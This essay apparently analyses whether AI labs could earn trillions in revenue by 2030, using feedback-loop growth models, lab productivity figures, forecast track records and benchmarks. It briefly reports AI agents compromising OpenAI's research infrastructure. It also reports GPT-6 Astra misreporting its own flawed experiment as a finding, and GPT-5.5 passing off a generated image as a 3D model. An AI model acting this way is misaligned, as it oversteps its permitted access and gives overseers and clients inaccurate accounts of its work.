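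Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. With that share and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between thinking and everything else, Jones and Tonetti's bottleneck formula implies that an infinite supply of AI researchers would raise research effort by only 50 percent. The limit would loosen as better software made experiments cheaper. But the elasticity is unknown, and Tadepalli notes that published estimates range from no substitution to fairly easy substitution.

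*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy, where discoveries in one field help research in others and higher output pays for more research. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (World Commerce Review, 2026), explosive growth requires each dollar the economy spends on running AI to eventually return more than a dollar of output.

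| Paper | What happens to computing power | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | Stays fixed while software improves | Progress could accelerate greatly, but it is unlikely to head for infinity |
| Tadepalli | Stays fixed; only the chips that run AI researchers count | An explosion occurs in 49 percent of simulations |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Stays fixed in the main estimate; shortages can weaken the loop | Acceleration does not yet sustain itself, but soon could |
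| Davidson and colleagues | Can grow, because higher output pays for more research | Growth runs away within six years in one simulation |

The last two conclusions are compatible, and Basil Halperin co-wrote both papers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the research. The six-year simulation assumes that AI has fully automated software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

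Ord's doubts are about how long it takes to improve AI, rather than about chips. AI improves in rounds, because people or AI systems have to design, train and test each new system before it can help build the next. For growth to become infinite by a finite date, infinitely many rounds would have to fit in before that date, so the length of a round would have to shrink towards zero. Some rounds can be very short, such as rewriting the software around a model, but training a better model takes months, and replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades.

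If each new model took at least three months to develop and was 50 percent more efficient than the last, efficiency would grow at most fivefold a year. That is about twice the annual increase that Tadepalli estimates for recent years. Revenue in 2030 depends far more on this maximum rate than on whether efficiency would, in theory, grow toward infinity.

Tadepalli treats research as a collection of tasks, some of which only people can do. AI has to take over those remaining tasks fast enough, or they hold everything else back. It also has to become more efficient fast enough, or the same chips are spread over more and more tasks. The conditions are:

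- Efficiency: λη > β
- Capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

μ measures how quickly the human-only share of tasks shrinks as technology improves, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Dividing the left side of each condition by the right gives central estimates of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, so efficiency is the likelier obstacle.

The 49 percent in the table is the share of simulations that produced an explosion when the inputs varied over their published ranges, and Tadepalli warns that it isn't the probability of one. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. These results also leave out the chips that experiments and training need, so they probably overstate the likelihood of an explosion on fixed hardware.

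The capability estimate looks comfortable but depends on a bold assumption. It starts from the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long they take a person. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI research has a similar mix of long and short tasks to a set of 96 test tasks, in which case each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. It isn't obvious that choosing a research direction can be measured by task length.

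The loop would be stronger if AI designed better chips and automated factories built more of them. In another analysis, Forethought puts the chance that software improvements alone would sustain accelerating progress at about 50 percent, compared with about 65 percent for better chip technology alone and 80 percent for chip production alone. These figures are judgments, and the loops with better odds are slower because chip factories take years to build.

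### How close is the loop to sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the return to research effort (the same ratio as λ/β), the rise in research effort when AI gets more capable, and the rise in capability when software gets more efficient. They set the return to research at 1 and the effect of efficiency on capability at 6.5. The rise in research effort then has to exceed 1/6.5, which means one extra point on the index must make research about 15 percent more productive.

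The actual gain per point has been about 9 percent at most. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points over the same period, which works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded. At 15 percent per point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably smaller than 9 percent.

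That threshold is uncertain, though, because it assumes that software efficiency triples every year, and the same paper cites another estimate of tenfold. The tenfold estimate raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to roughly 7 percent, which is below 9. The effect of each new point is probably rising too, since an AI that can run a whole experiment helps much more than one that can complete a line of code. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that progress wasn't self-reinforcing in the past two years, but weak evidence about the next two.

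### What the labs have measured

OpenAI published the most detailed figures in November, in *Research acceleration* (2026), which measured how its coding agents were speeding up research and where they still struggled. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. In October, agents working without human help completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

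A success rate of 46 percent would make the work only about 1.9 times as fast, even if agents did that share of it instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. For the code that runs models, the same calculation gives 1.3 times. Agents also help with tasks they can't finish alone, which would raise these figures, but people have to check the results, which would lower them.

An earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), explains why running more agents doesn't speed up progress in proportion. By mid-August, the research organisation's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. But more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded in the previous six months had needed a person to step in, and agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also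 had much more computing power, so the agents don't explain the whole increase.

Anthropic's figures show a similar shift. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its software, and that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Progress has not necessarily increased by the same factor.

OpenAI doesn't expect its overall progress to keep up with measures like these. As agents do more of the work, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and slow progress, and computing power may also become a tighter limit. The company says its measurements fit many employees' impression that agents are meaningfully speeding up research, but an impression isn't a measure of how large the speed-up is.

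### Better products sooner

Faster research could raise revenue most obviously by bringing forward models that customers will pay more for. OpenAI has to grow by about 70 percent a year to meet its 2030 target and about 130 percent a year to reach three times that target. If all its growth came from better models, doubling the pace of progress would fit two years of growth into one, and revenue would rise by 189 percent a year. Progress about 1.6 times as fast would be enough to reach three times the target.

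Much of the growth comes from customers learning to use models that already exist. If better models accounted for only half of it, progress would have to be a little over twice as fast. The speed-up would have to be larger if it started late. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the speed-up began only then, progress would have to be about twice as fast with better models driving all of the growth, or nearly three times as fast with them driving half.

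These multiples are within the range considered by people who take the feedback loop seriously. But the estimate assumes that faster AI research produces models that are better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI software, from broad ones, which raise output in the rest of the economy. Progress on narrow capabilities could speed up without faster progress on broad ones, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but it can take months to find out whether a negotiation or a hiring decision went well.

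The labs would still benefit from a narrow acceleration, since programming tools already bring in much of their revenue. It would help them far less with the rest of remote work, which they would need for revenue in the trillions.

Higher revenue would pay for more chips and data, which would improve the models further. Cunningham and colleagues say this loop already operates inside individual companies. They also note that investors, rather than customers, finance most of what the labs spend. A lab that convinced investors an explosion was coming could therefore buy the computing power for it well before its sales rose.

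### Cheaper AI work

More efficient software also gets more work out of each gigawatt, and competing labs tend to pass the saving on to customers. Ord points out that the feedback equation describes this sort of progress, in which AI of a given ability becomes cheaper to run. He calls it a "labour explosion" because it multiplies the number of AI workers without making any of them smarter.

An intelligence explosion that only made today's AI cheaper could reduce the labs' revenue. If efficiency rose tenfold and prices fell by nine-tenths, the labs would have to sell ten times as much work to earn the same amount. In the earlier growth model with an elasticity of 0.5, a price cut of that size reduced revenue by nearly two-thirds. The explosion could cause this fall within months instead of years.

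A lab with a large enough lead wouldn't have to cut its prices. A rival six months behind needs about 1.4 times as much computing power to do the same work if efficiency doubles every 12 months, and eight times as much if it doubles every two months. Ord expects self-improvement to widen such gaps and make it more likely that one company takes the whole market. Revenue could then come closer to the monopoly case, in which developers earn trillions, but most of it would go to a single lab.

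### Computing power moved to research

Chips that are running AI researchers can't serve customers at the same time. OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $50 billion in November. If half of its computing capacity served customers, as in 2025, moving a quarter of that half to research would cut the run rate by about $12.5 billion unless prices rose.

OpenAI reported in *How agents are transforming work* that the median person in its research department used 56 times as much AI in June 2026 as in November 2025. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers were using as much as $23,000 a day by November.

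This is probably still a small part of what OpenAI could sell. If 2,000 people each used an average of $3,000 a day on 250 working days a year, the total would be $1.5 billion, or 3 percent of the run rate. Both the headcount and the average are guesses. But another 56-fold increase would bring the total to $84 billion a year, more than OpenAI now earns from all its customers. Research on that scale would need much more efficient models, many more chips or fewer customers.

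Anthropic seems willing to give up some sales to stay ahead in research, since its prospectus describes falling behind as a threat to the whole business. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. The warning is partly a legal precaution, and it doesn't show that the plan will work.

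Anthropic could also afford to do so. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, nearly twice what it has promised to pay, mostly for computing, in the 12 months after September 2026.

### Why revenue could fall during an explosion

Suppose a lab would normally earn $100 billion this year and $170 billion next year. It moves 30 percent of its customer-serving capacity to research, so it earns only $70 billion this year. The research produces a much better model, which raises next year's revenue to $230 billion. Over the two years, the lab earns $300 billion instead of $270 billion.

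Customers would be competing for less capacity, which would raise prices and make the dip in revenue smaller. A lab that expected a very large advantage might still accept a deeper dip, especially if it thought a rival was about to do the same. Customers could also deepen the dip by waiting, since a company that expects a far better model in three months has little reason to sign a long contract for the current one or rebuild its software around it.

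Safety problems could also keep a better model off the market. On July 20, OpenAI shut down a system it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, of the latest models it planned to release. In August, early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions. Faster research would give a lab more such problems to solve in less time, and the lab could keep using a model internally while customers waited.

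The August restrictions didn't free much computing power for customers either. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week, but increased use by other models offset about 85 percent of the decline, as one would expect at a company short of chips.

The delay matters most for Anthropic's threshold of $600 billion in 2028. If Anthropic automated its AI research early that year, it might spend much of the year moving chips to research, testing new models and waiting for customers to adopt them. Its revenue could then miss the threshold in 2028 but far exceed it two or three years later.

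## How soon do forecasts put trillions in revenue?

OpenAI and Anthropic together had a run rate of about $131 billion in autumn 2026. If that total grew by the same factor every year, it would reach a given level after:

Years = ln(target / current run rate) / ln(yearly growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The total has to grow about 15-fold to reach $2 trillion, which takes two and a half years if it triples every year. The table counts from October 31, 2026.

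| Growth per year | Example | Reaches $1 trillion | Reaches $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | Anthropic in 2024 and 2025 | September 2027 | January 2028 |
| 3-fold | OpenAI in 2025 | September 2028 | April 2029 |
| 2-fold | Google when it first earned $10 billion a year | October 2029 | October 2030 |
| 1.7-fold | What the two labs need to meet their own targets | August 2030 | December 2031 |
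| 1.3-fold | Typical growth of seven US giants between $10 billion and $100 billion | Mid-2034 | Early 2037 |

These dates are for the run rate. Revenue over twelve full months would reach the same levels about five or six months later.

The sum of the two run rates is approximate because the labs count sales through cloud partners differently. Investors who tried to convert the figures concluded that they lacked the information to do it accurately, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (Dong, 2026). The difference has little effect on these dates, since using the higher figure of $70 billion for OpenAI would bring the $2 trillion date forward by about six weeks at threefold growth and two and a half months at twofold growth.

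Constant growth is a much more doubtful assumption. The labs' combined run rate grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 7.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, according to You and Bye. Growth has slowed since. In October the total rose from about $121 billion to $131 billion, an annual rate of 2.6-fold, and all of the increase came from Anthropic. OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below what the company had expected, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

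You and Bye describe how growth might fade as the business matures, from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50 percent and finally to 20 or 30 percent. If each of the first three stages lasted a year and growth then settled at 25 percent, the two labs would pass $1 trillion in mid-2029 but wouldn't reach $2 trillion until early 2032. Someone who expected this slowdown and someone who expected threefold growth to continue would predict the same revenue for October 2027, but their dates for reaching $2 trillion would be three years apart.

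### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the best-known forecast of trillions. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he found it hard to see how there wouldn't be trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030. He seems to have meant the whole industry, since he declined to give figures for Anthropic. He also has an incentive to forecast high revenue, because Anthropic needs investors to believe in very large markets.

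Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a data center", by which he means AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use the same software as a person working at a computer. He gave it a 90 percent chance of arriving within ten years and roughly even odds of arriving within one to three. He thought trillions in revenue might follow a year or two later. He allowed that it could take as long as five years, but was sceptical that it would.

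In his slow case, this AI arrives in 2028, when the industry earns in the low hundreds of billions of dollars, and revenue reaches trillions two years later. Two labs alone already have a run rate of $131 billion, so revenue is ahead of that path, but the technology's arrival date is still uncertain. If the AI arrived in 2028 and revenue then took five years to reach trillions, it would get there in 2033.

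Patel asked why a company with these expectations wasn't buying far more computing power. Amodei answered with an example in which Anthropic's revenue run rate, about $10 billion at the start of 2026, grows tenfold a year for two more years and reaches $1 trillion at the end of 2027. To serve that many customers, the company would have to order computing power a year or two ahead and commit to perhaps $1 trillion a year for five years. If revenue then came to $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. With fivefold growth a year, revenue would be only $250 billion, a quarter of the yearly computing bill.

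Amodei can therefore think trillions in revenue are likely and still buy only enough computing to support hundreds of billions. His caution shows that he isn't sure enough of the date to stake the company on it, but it isn't evidence that he privately doubts the forecast.

The first year of Amodei's example has gone almost as he described. Anthropic was at $81 billion at the end of October and would need to grow 11 percent a month to reach $100 billion by the end of December. It grew 14 percent in October. Amodei had guessed that growth would slow somewhat during the year.

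He also made a calculation for the whole industry, which he said was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026. If that amount tripled every year, companies would build about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt, that capacity alone would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. Companies would spend this money on computing, and they would earn it back as revenue only if customers wanted the work. The calculation extends a trend and gives little independent reason to expect the trend to continue.

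### How earlier forecasts have done

Several people published revenue forecasts before the surge of 2026, and enough time has passed to check them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that AI revenue would reach a run rate of roughly $100 billion, when OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning only a few billion a year. In June 2026, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* judged revenue to be well behind his prediction, using spring figures of about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion to $20 billion for Anthropic. Those figures were already out of date, since Anthropic's run rate had reached $47 billion in May. The two labs together passed $100 billion by August, although neither has done so alone.

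*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a fictional leading lab that automates its own research during 2027. It forecast that the lab would have a revenue run rate of $18 billion at the end of 2025. AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The scenario's figure for 2026 is $55 billion. Anthropic has exceeded that by almost half, according to its own method of counting revenue, and OpenAI is slightly below it. FutureSearch (2025), which helped write parts of the scenario, argued that OpenAI could reach $100 billion by mid-2027.

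| Forecast | Made in | Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Run rate of about $100 billion | Two labs passed it together by August |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | Leading lab at $55 billion in 2026 | Anthropic at $81 billion, OpenAI near $50 billion |
| FutureSearch | 2025 | OpenAI at $100 billion by mid-2027 | OpenAI about halfway |
| OpenAI's own projection | 2025 | Revenue of about $30 billion in 2026 | About $35 billion expected |
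| Forum calculation | 2025 | Industry at $2 trillion by late 2029 | Ahead of its trend |
| Amodei | 2026 | Trillions before 2030 | Open |

*AI 2027* has predicted revenue more accurately than capability. In February 2026, AI Futures, the group behind the scenario, estimated that quantitative measures were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace overall, even though revenue was slightly ahead. By August, the overall pace was 70 to 90 percent, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). The scenario's revenue also grows less dramatically than its technology, roughly tripling each year, so the leading lab earns about $100 billion a year around the time AI takes over its research. If that growth continued, the lab's annual revenue would reach $1 trillion in the second half of 2029. Meeting the revenue predictions is therefore not evidence that AI is about to start improving itself.

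The August update also uses revenue to forecast when AI will automate coding. So far the leading lab's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow, so they assumed it would be five- to sevenfold a year. Even that now looks high, because Anthropic's run rate rose about 25 percent between the end of July and the end of October, a pace of 2.4-fold a year. Growth was faster in October, but if that pace continued for a year, the run rate would still rise slightly less than fivefold.

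The forum calculation in the table is simpler. It starts from industry revenue of about $20 billion in 2025, triples it every year, and reaches $2 trillion in a little over four years. The writer chose $2 trillion because remote work is worth about $20 trillion a year and AI companies might keep a tenth of that, the same share as in the worked example on wages. One year of tripling would have brought revenue to $60 billion, less than half of what OpenAI and Anthropic now earn. But the writer had little confidence in the method and gave only about a 30 percent chance that this growth would continue until revenue reached $2 trillion.

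Heninger and Kidd (2025) did a similar calculation for OpenAI alone in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1.4 trillion in 2029, while the company was then projecting only $100 billion to $125 billion. For 2026, OpenAI expects about $35 billion, according to Dong, which is less than the roughly $41 billion the old trend implied but more than the company had projected.

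Heninger and Kidd also found a reason why investors can't keep funding growth like this. The capital that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had raised was growing between 2.2-fold and 3.5-fold a year. Those trends would bring the total to about $23 trillion by July 2030, well above the $14.3 trillion held by all the world's sovereign wealth funds. Before then, the labs must either pay for most of their expansion out of sales or expand more slowly.

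Forecasters who expected lower revenue have mostly been less accurate. AI Futures notes that participants in a forecasting survey for 2025 underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. This record is short and covers a period when growth kept speeding up, so it doesn't show how accurate extrapolation would be if the trend changed.

### Has any company grown like this before?

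In 2025 OpenAI expected $13 billion in revenue that year and projected $100 billion for 2028. Epoch AI (2025) found no company that had grown from around $10 billion to $100 billion that quickly. Tesla and Meta were the fastest in the United States, at seven years. Nvidia, Apple and Amazon took eight, Walmart nine and Google ten. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, took five. Epoch AI concluded from this record that OpenAI would probably miss its projection.

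Anthropic's annual revenue may pass $100 billion in 2027. It was about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Dong, and will be about $53 billion in 2026 if sales hold at October's pace. Growth of 89 percent the next year would then take it past $100 billion. If sales instead stayed at October's pace through 2027, revenue that year would still be about $81 billion.

OpenAI has also broken a record for revenue growth, despite its disappointing autumn. Epoch AI found only three companies with revenue above $10 billion that had more than doubled it in a year: Nvidia, which did so twice, the drug maker Gilead Sciences and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy. None grew more than about 2.3-fold. For OpenAI, going from $13 billion to $35 billion would be a 2.7-fold increase.

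Of those three companies, though, only Nvidia kept growing, because its customers kept buying more chips. Gilead had a new drug for hepatitis C and Cheniere benefited from a jump in gas prices, but revenue at both companies levelled off and then fell over the next two years. Coding agents might turn out to be like the hepatitis drug, which met one large demand quickly, or like Nvidia's chips.

The historical record no longer gives much reason to doubt that a lab can quickly reach $100 billion in annual revenue. But no company has ever reached $1 trillion, and the largest in the world have revenues of hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

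Epoch AI also estimated how much OpenAI's current and near-term products could earn. If remote work accounts for about a fifth of world output, AI makes that work 10 percent more productive, and the lab keeps 10 percent of the gain, revenue would be about $220 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn about 60 percent of that. Revenue would reach $2 trillion if AI made remote work 30 percent more productive and the labs kept 30 percent of the gain. Better models might raise productivity that much, but competition among labs makes it harder for them to keep that share of the gain.

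### Why firms might adopt AI slowly

Amodei is more certain about the technology than about how fast customers will adopt it. He told Patel that Claude Code takes a developer minutes to install, yet large companies start using it months later than individual programmers and small start-ups do, because lawyers have to review it and security staff have to approve it. An executive also has to be persuaded that it's worth $50 million, and then has to explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will use it. Some older software has to be rewritten before AI can work with it.

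Most of these delays last months, or perhaps a year or two, and would have to last far longer to push trillions in revenue into the 2040s. They do add up when a company adopts AI one department at a time, so a company whose programmers started using it in 2026 may not extend it to its accountants until 2028. Amodei thinks AI will spread much faster than any earlier technology, but he doesn't expect revenue to grow faster than three- to tenfold a year once it is in the hundreds of billions, a limit that is still very high for a business of that size.

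Patel suspects that people blame slow adoption when the real problem is that AI can't yet do the job. Firms hire people all the time, although a new employee needs months to learn the work and may turn out to be a bad choice. An AI model could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and the company could run as many copies of a proven model as it liked. If AI were as capable as a good employee, adopting it ought to be easier than hiring a person.

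Patel gave his own business as an example. He has tried for years to give AI models tasks such as picking the best clips from a transcript. They do these tasks moderately well, but he can't teach them his taste over several months as he can with an editor, so he still pays people. Amodei replied that programmers rarely complain about this, because a model can read the whole codebase before it starts. Patel answered that coding is unusual in that so much of what a worker needs to know is written down in one place.

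This disagreement matters for revenue because coding has produced so much of it. If Patel is right, sales could slow once most programmers use AI, and would pick up again only after models learned to improve on the job. Amodei thought the labs had a good chance of achieving this within a year or two, and that models could earn trillions without it.

Customers may also be buying AI before they know what it is worth. Patel cited a METR trial of early-2025 AI tools in which experienced developers felt faster but were about 20 percent slower. A later METR study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks this estimate is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The newer result supports some spending on coding tools, but it doesn't clearly support a tenfold increase every year.

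### What the forecasters disagree about

Surveys of experts give much later dates than Amodei does, but for a harder milestone. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AI reaches the milestone this century.

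A single occupation that AI couldn't automate would delay that milestone but hardly affect the labs' revenue. In the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario, firms use AI for only 12 percent of all work tasks, yet spending on it could bring developers about $1.7 trillion a year. Someone could therefore accept the survey's median and still expect trillions in revenue around 2030. The median does conflict with Amodei's forecast of AI capability, since he gives a 90 percent chance of something similar to the milestone by about 2036.

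*AI 2027* makes its writers' forecasts look further from the survey's than they are. One writer gives a 60 percent chance that AI will automate coding at the leading lab by January 2030, and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. These forecasts assume that only technical difficulty slows the labs down, so allowing for regulation or a financial crisis would make them later.

If trillions in revenue require AI as capable as Amodei describes, the date depends mostly on when that AI arrives. Estimates of its arrival span more than twenty years, while Amodei's estimate of the adoption lag ranges from one year to five. Extrapolating revenue gives such precise dates because it avoids both questions. It works only if whatever caused past growth continues, and You and Bye distinguish two possible causes. One is progress, where people find new uses for each better model. The other is diffusion, where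 more customers start using existing capabilities, and this slows after a few years as fewer potential customers remain.

After ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold, to $1 billion a year in 2023, and then threefold in 2024. If the surge from coding agents slows in the same way, reaching $2 trillion in revenue by 2029 would probably take at least one more surge, in work other than programming.

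OpenAI's flat autumn revenue is some evidence that progress matters more than diffusion. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that its customers haven't increased their spending, which insiders blame largely on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. If steady diffusion were driving sales, a mediocre new model shouldn't have stopped them from growing. But some customers probably took their new spending to Anthropic or Google, in which case diffusion continued without benefiting OpenAI.

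Diffusion alone could still bring in a lot of money. You and Bye argue that if benchmark scores keep rising and the two labs' combined revenue exceeds $300 billion a year by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if models stop improving at that point. At October's pace, the two labs would be earning about $290 billion a year by then. But "eventually" could mean well after 2030, because growth from diffusion alone slows as the market fills up.

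## Which signs would appear first in AI capabilities and lab accounts?

Predicting before 2030 whether the labs will earn trillions means distinguishing the high-revenue scenario from three others. In the high-revenue scenario, the labs earn at least three times their autumn 2026 targets. In on-target growth, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about the $550 billion a year they have projected. In the cheap AI scenario, models become as capable as in the high-revenue scenario, but competition pushes their price close to the cost of running them. In a failed boom, customers buy much less than the labs have arranged to supply, and investors lose much of what they spent on data centres.

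A sign is useful only if these futures predict different values for it. For any two futures A and B, the rule is:

New odds = old odds × (chance of the sign in A / chance of the sign in B)

Suppose someone thinks the high-revenue and cheap-AI scenarios are equally likely. A high score on an AI capability test might have an 80 percent chance in the high-revenue scenario and a 70 percent chance in the cheap-AI scenario. Seeing that score would raise the probability of high revenue only from 50 to 53 percent. Wider profit margins might have a 60 percent chance in the high-revenue scenario and a 10 percent chance in the cheap-AI scenario, so seeing them instead would raise the probability from 50 to 86 percent.

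The predictions in this table are the author's judgement.

| Sign | High revenue | On-target growth | Cheap AI | Failed boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Most projects by 2028 | Steady rise | Most projects by 2028 | Levels off |
| METR's task length | Doubles two or three times a year | Doubles once or twice a year | Doubles two or three times a year | Growth slows sharply |
| GDPval | Near its ceiling | Near its ceiling | Near its ceiling | Near its ceiling |
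| Epoch AI's staff test | AI passes most tasks | AI passes some tasks | AI passes most tasks | AI passes few tasks |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | On or above trend | On trend | On or above trend | On or below trend |
| Growth in lab revenue | Doubles every year or faster | About 70 percent a year | Slows while use keeps rising | Stalls or reverses |
| Budgets that pay for AI | Wages | Mostly software | Wages, but for small sums | Software and trials, then cuts |
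| Price of the best models | Steady or rising | Falls slowly | Falls quickly towards cost | Falls as labs try to fill idle chips |
| Lab margins | Widen | Change little | Thin | Negative |
| Sales beyond coding | Large | Growing | Wide use, little revenue | Small |

The capability tests hardly distinguish the high-revenue scenario from the one where AI is cheap, because the models are equally good in both. Prices and margins distinguish them much better. But capability results come out within days or weeks of a new model's release, while accounts appear once a quarter and customers may take years to change how they work.

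### Can AI do a whole job?

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring whether AI could replace a remote worker. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, built it from 240 projects from the freelance market in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours and $140,000 of professional work, or about 25 hours and $600 each on average. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well.

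The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index came out. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent. Some of the improvement came from a better setup, in which a separate AI critic reviewed the work and sent it back for revision. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the best score would probably be higher today.

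One project was to make a new version of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's design was much better than those of earlier models, but up close its prongs were too crude for a jeweller to accept. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was a crude, untextured shape.

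Catching that kind of fake takes skill. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge instead of people, and the judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, almost three times the human evaluators' figure. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overrated the best ones. Customers have the same problem, and a firm that can't trust AI to check AI has to keep paying people to do it.

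The test also gives a rough idea of prices. The evaluators let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, a quarter of the average professional's fee. If it always spent the full amount, each acceptable result would cost about $950, more than hiring the freelancer. At a 60 percent success rate, the cost would fall to $250. These are upper limits, because many attempts cost less than the cap and a sensible customer would avoid projects that AI usually gets wrong. But they suggest that difficult work could sell for more than the 18 percent of the old wage that the high-revenue scenario needed in the earlier example.

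The index leaves out much of what an employee does. Its projects are self-contained, so the AI never has to attend meetings, learn a manager's preferences over several months or notice that the client asked for the wrong thing.

### Where scores have outrun usefulness

In March, GPT-5.4 matched or beat the human 83 percent of the time on OpenAI's GDPval, in which professionals compare AI's work with a human's. The newer GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index.

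The tasks explain most of the difference. In one example from Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a price quote from a supplied request and price list. In another, a government employee answers a question about a pension plan by email. Both are real office work, but someone has already decided what needs doing and gathered most of the material. With scores this high, GDPval is no longer much help in telling which future is coming.

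METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, measures the length of the tasks they can finish. It finds out how long a set of mostly software tasks takes skilled people, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve to the results:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If β is 0.6, a model with a 20-hour horizon succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of only about four hours, and employers usually need a higher success rate than that.

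Tadepalli's estimate that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023 implies almost sevenfold growth a year. That is strong evidence of progress in software, but it doesn't automatically apply to other remote work. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that took people longer, and the Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons fit this work poorly. An AI agent that can write a program in minutes may still fail to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly.

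Epoch AI ran a smaller but stricter test on its own staff's work. Stewart describes the 11 tasks it gave to six models, which included designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch AI marked the results by the standards it uses for employees, and a score of 100 percent would mean that it could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two top-scoring models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

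Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised the work on every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65 percent doesn't mean that AI can take over about two-thirds of the job. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who knew the subject would have to catch that mistake, which might take longer than doing the experiment.

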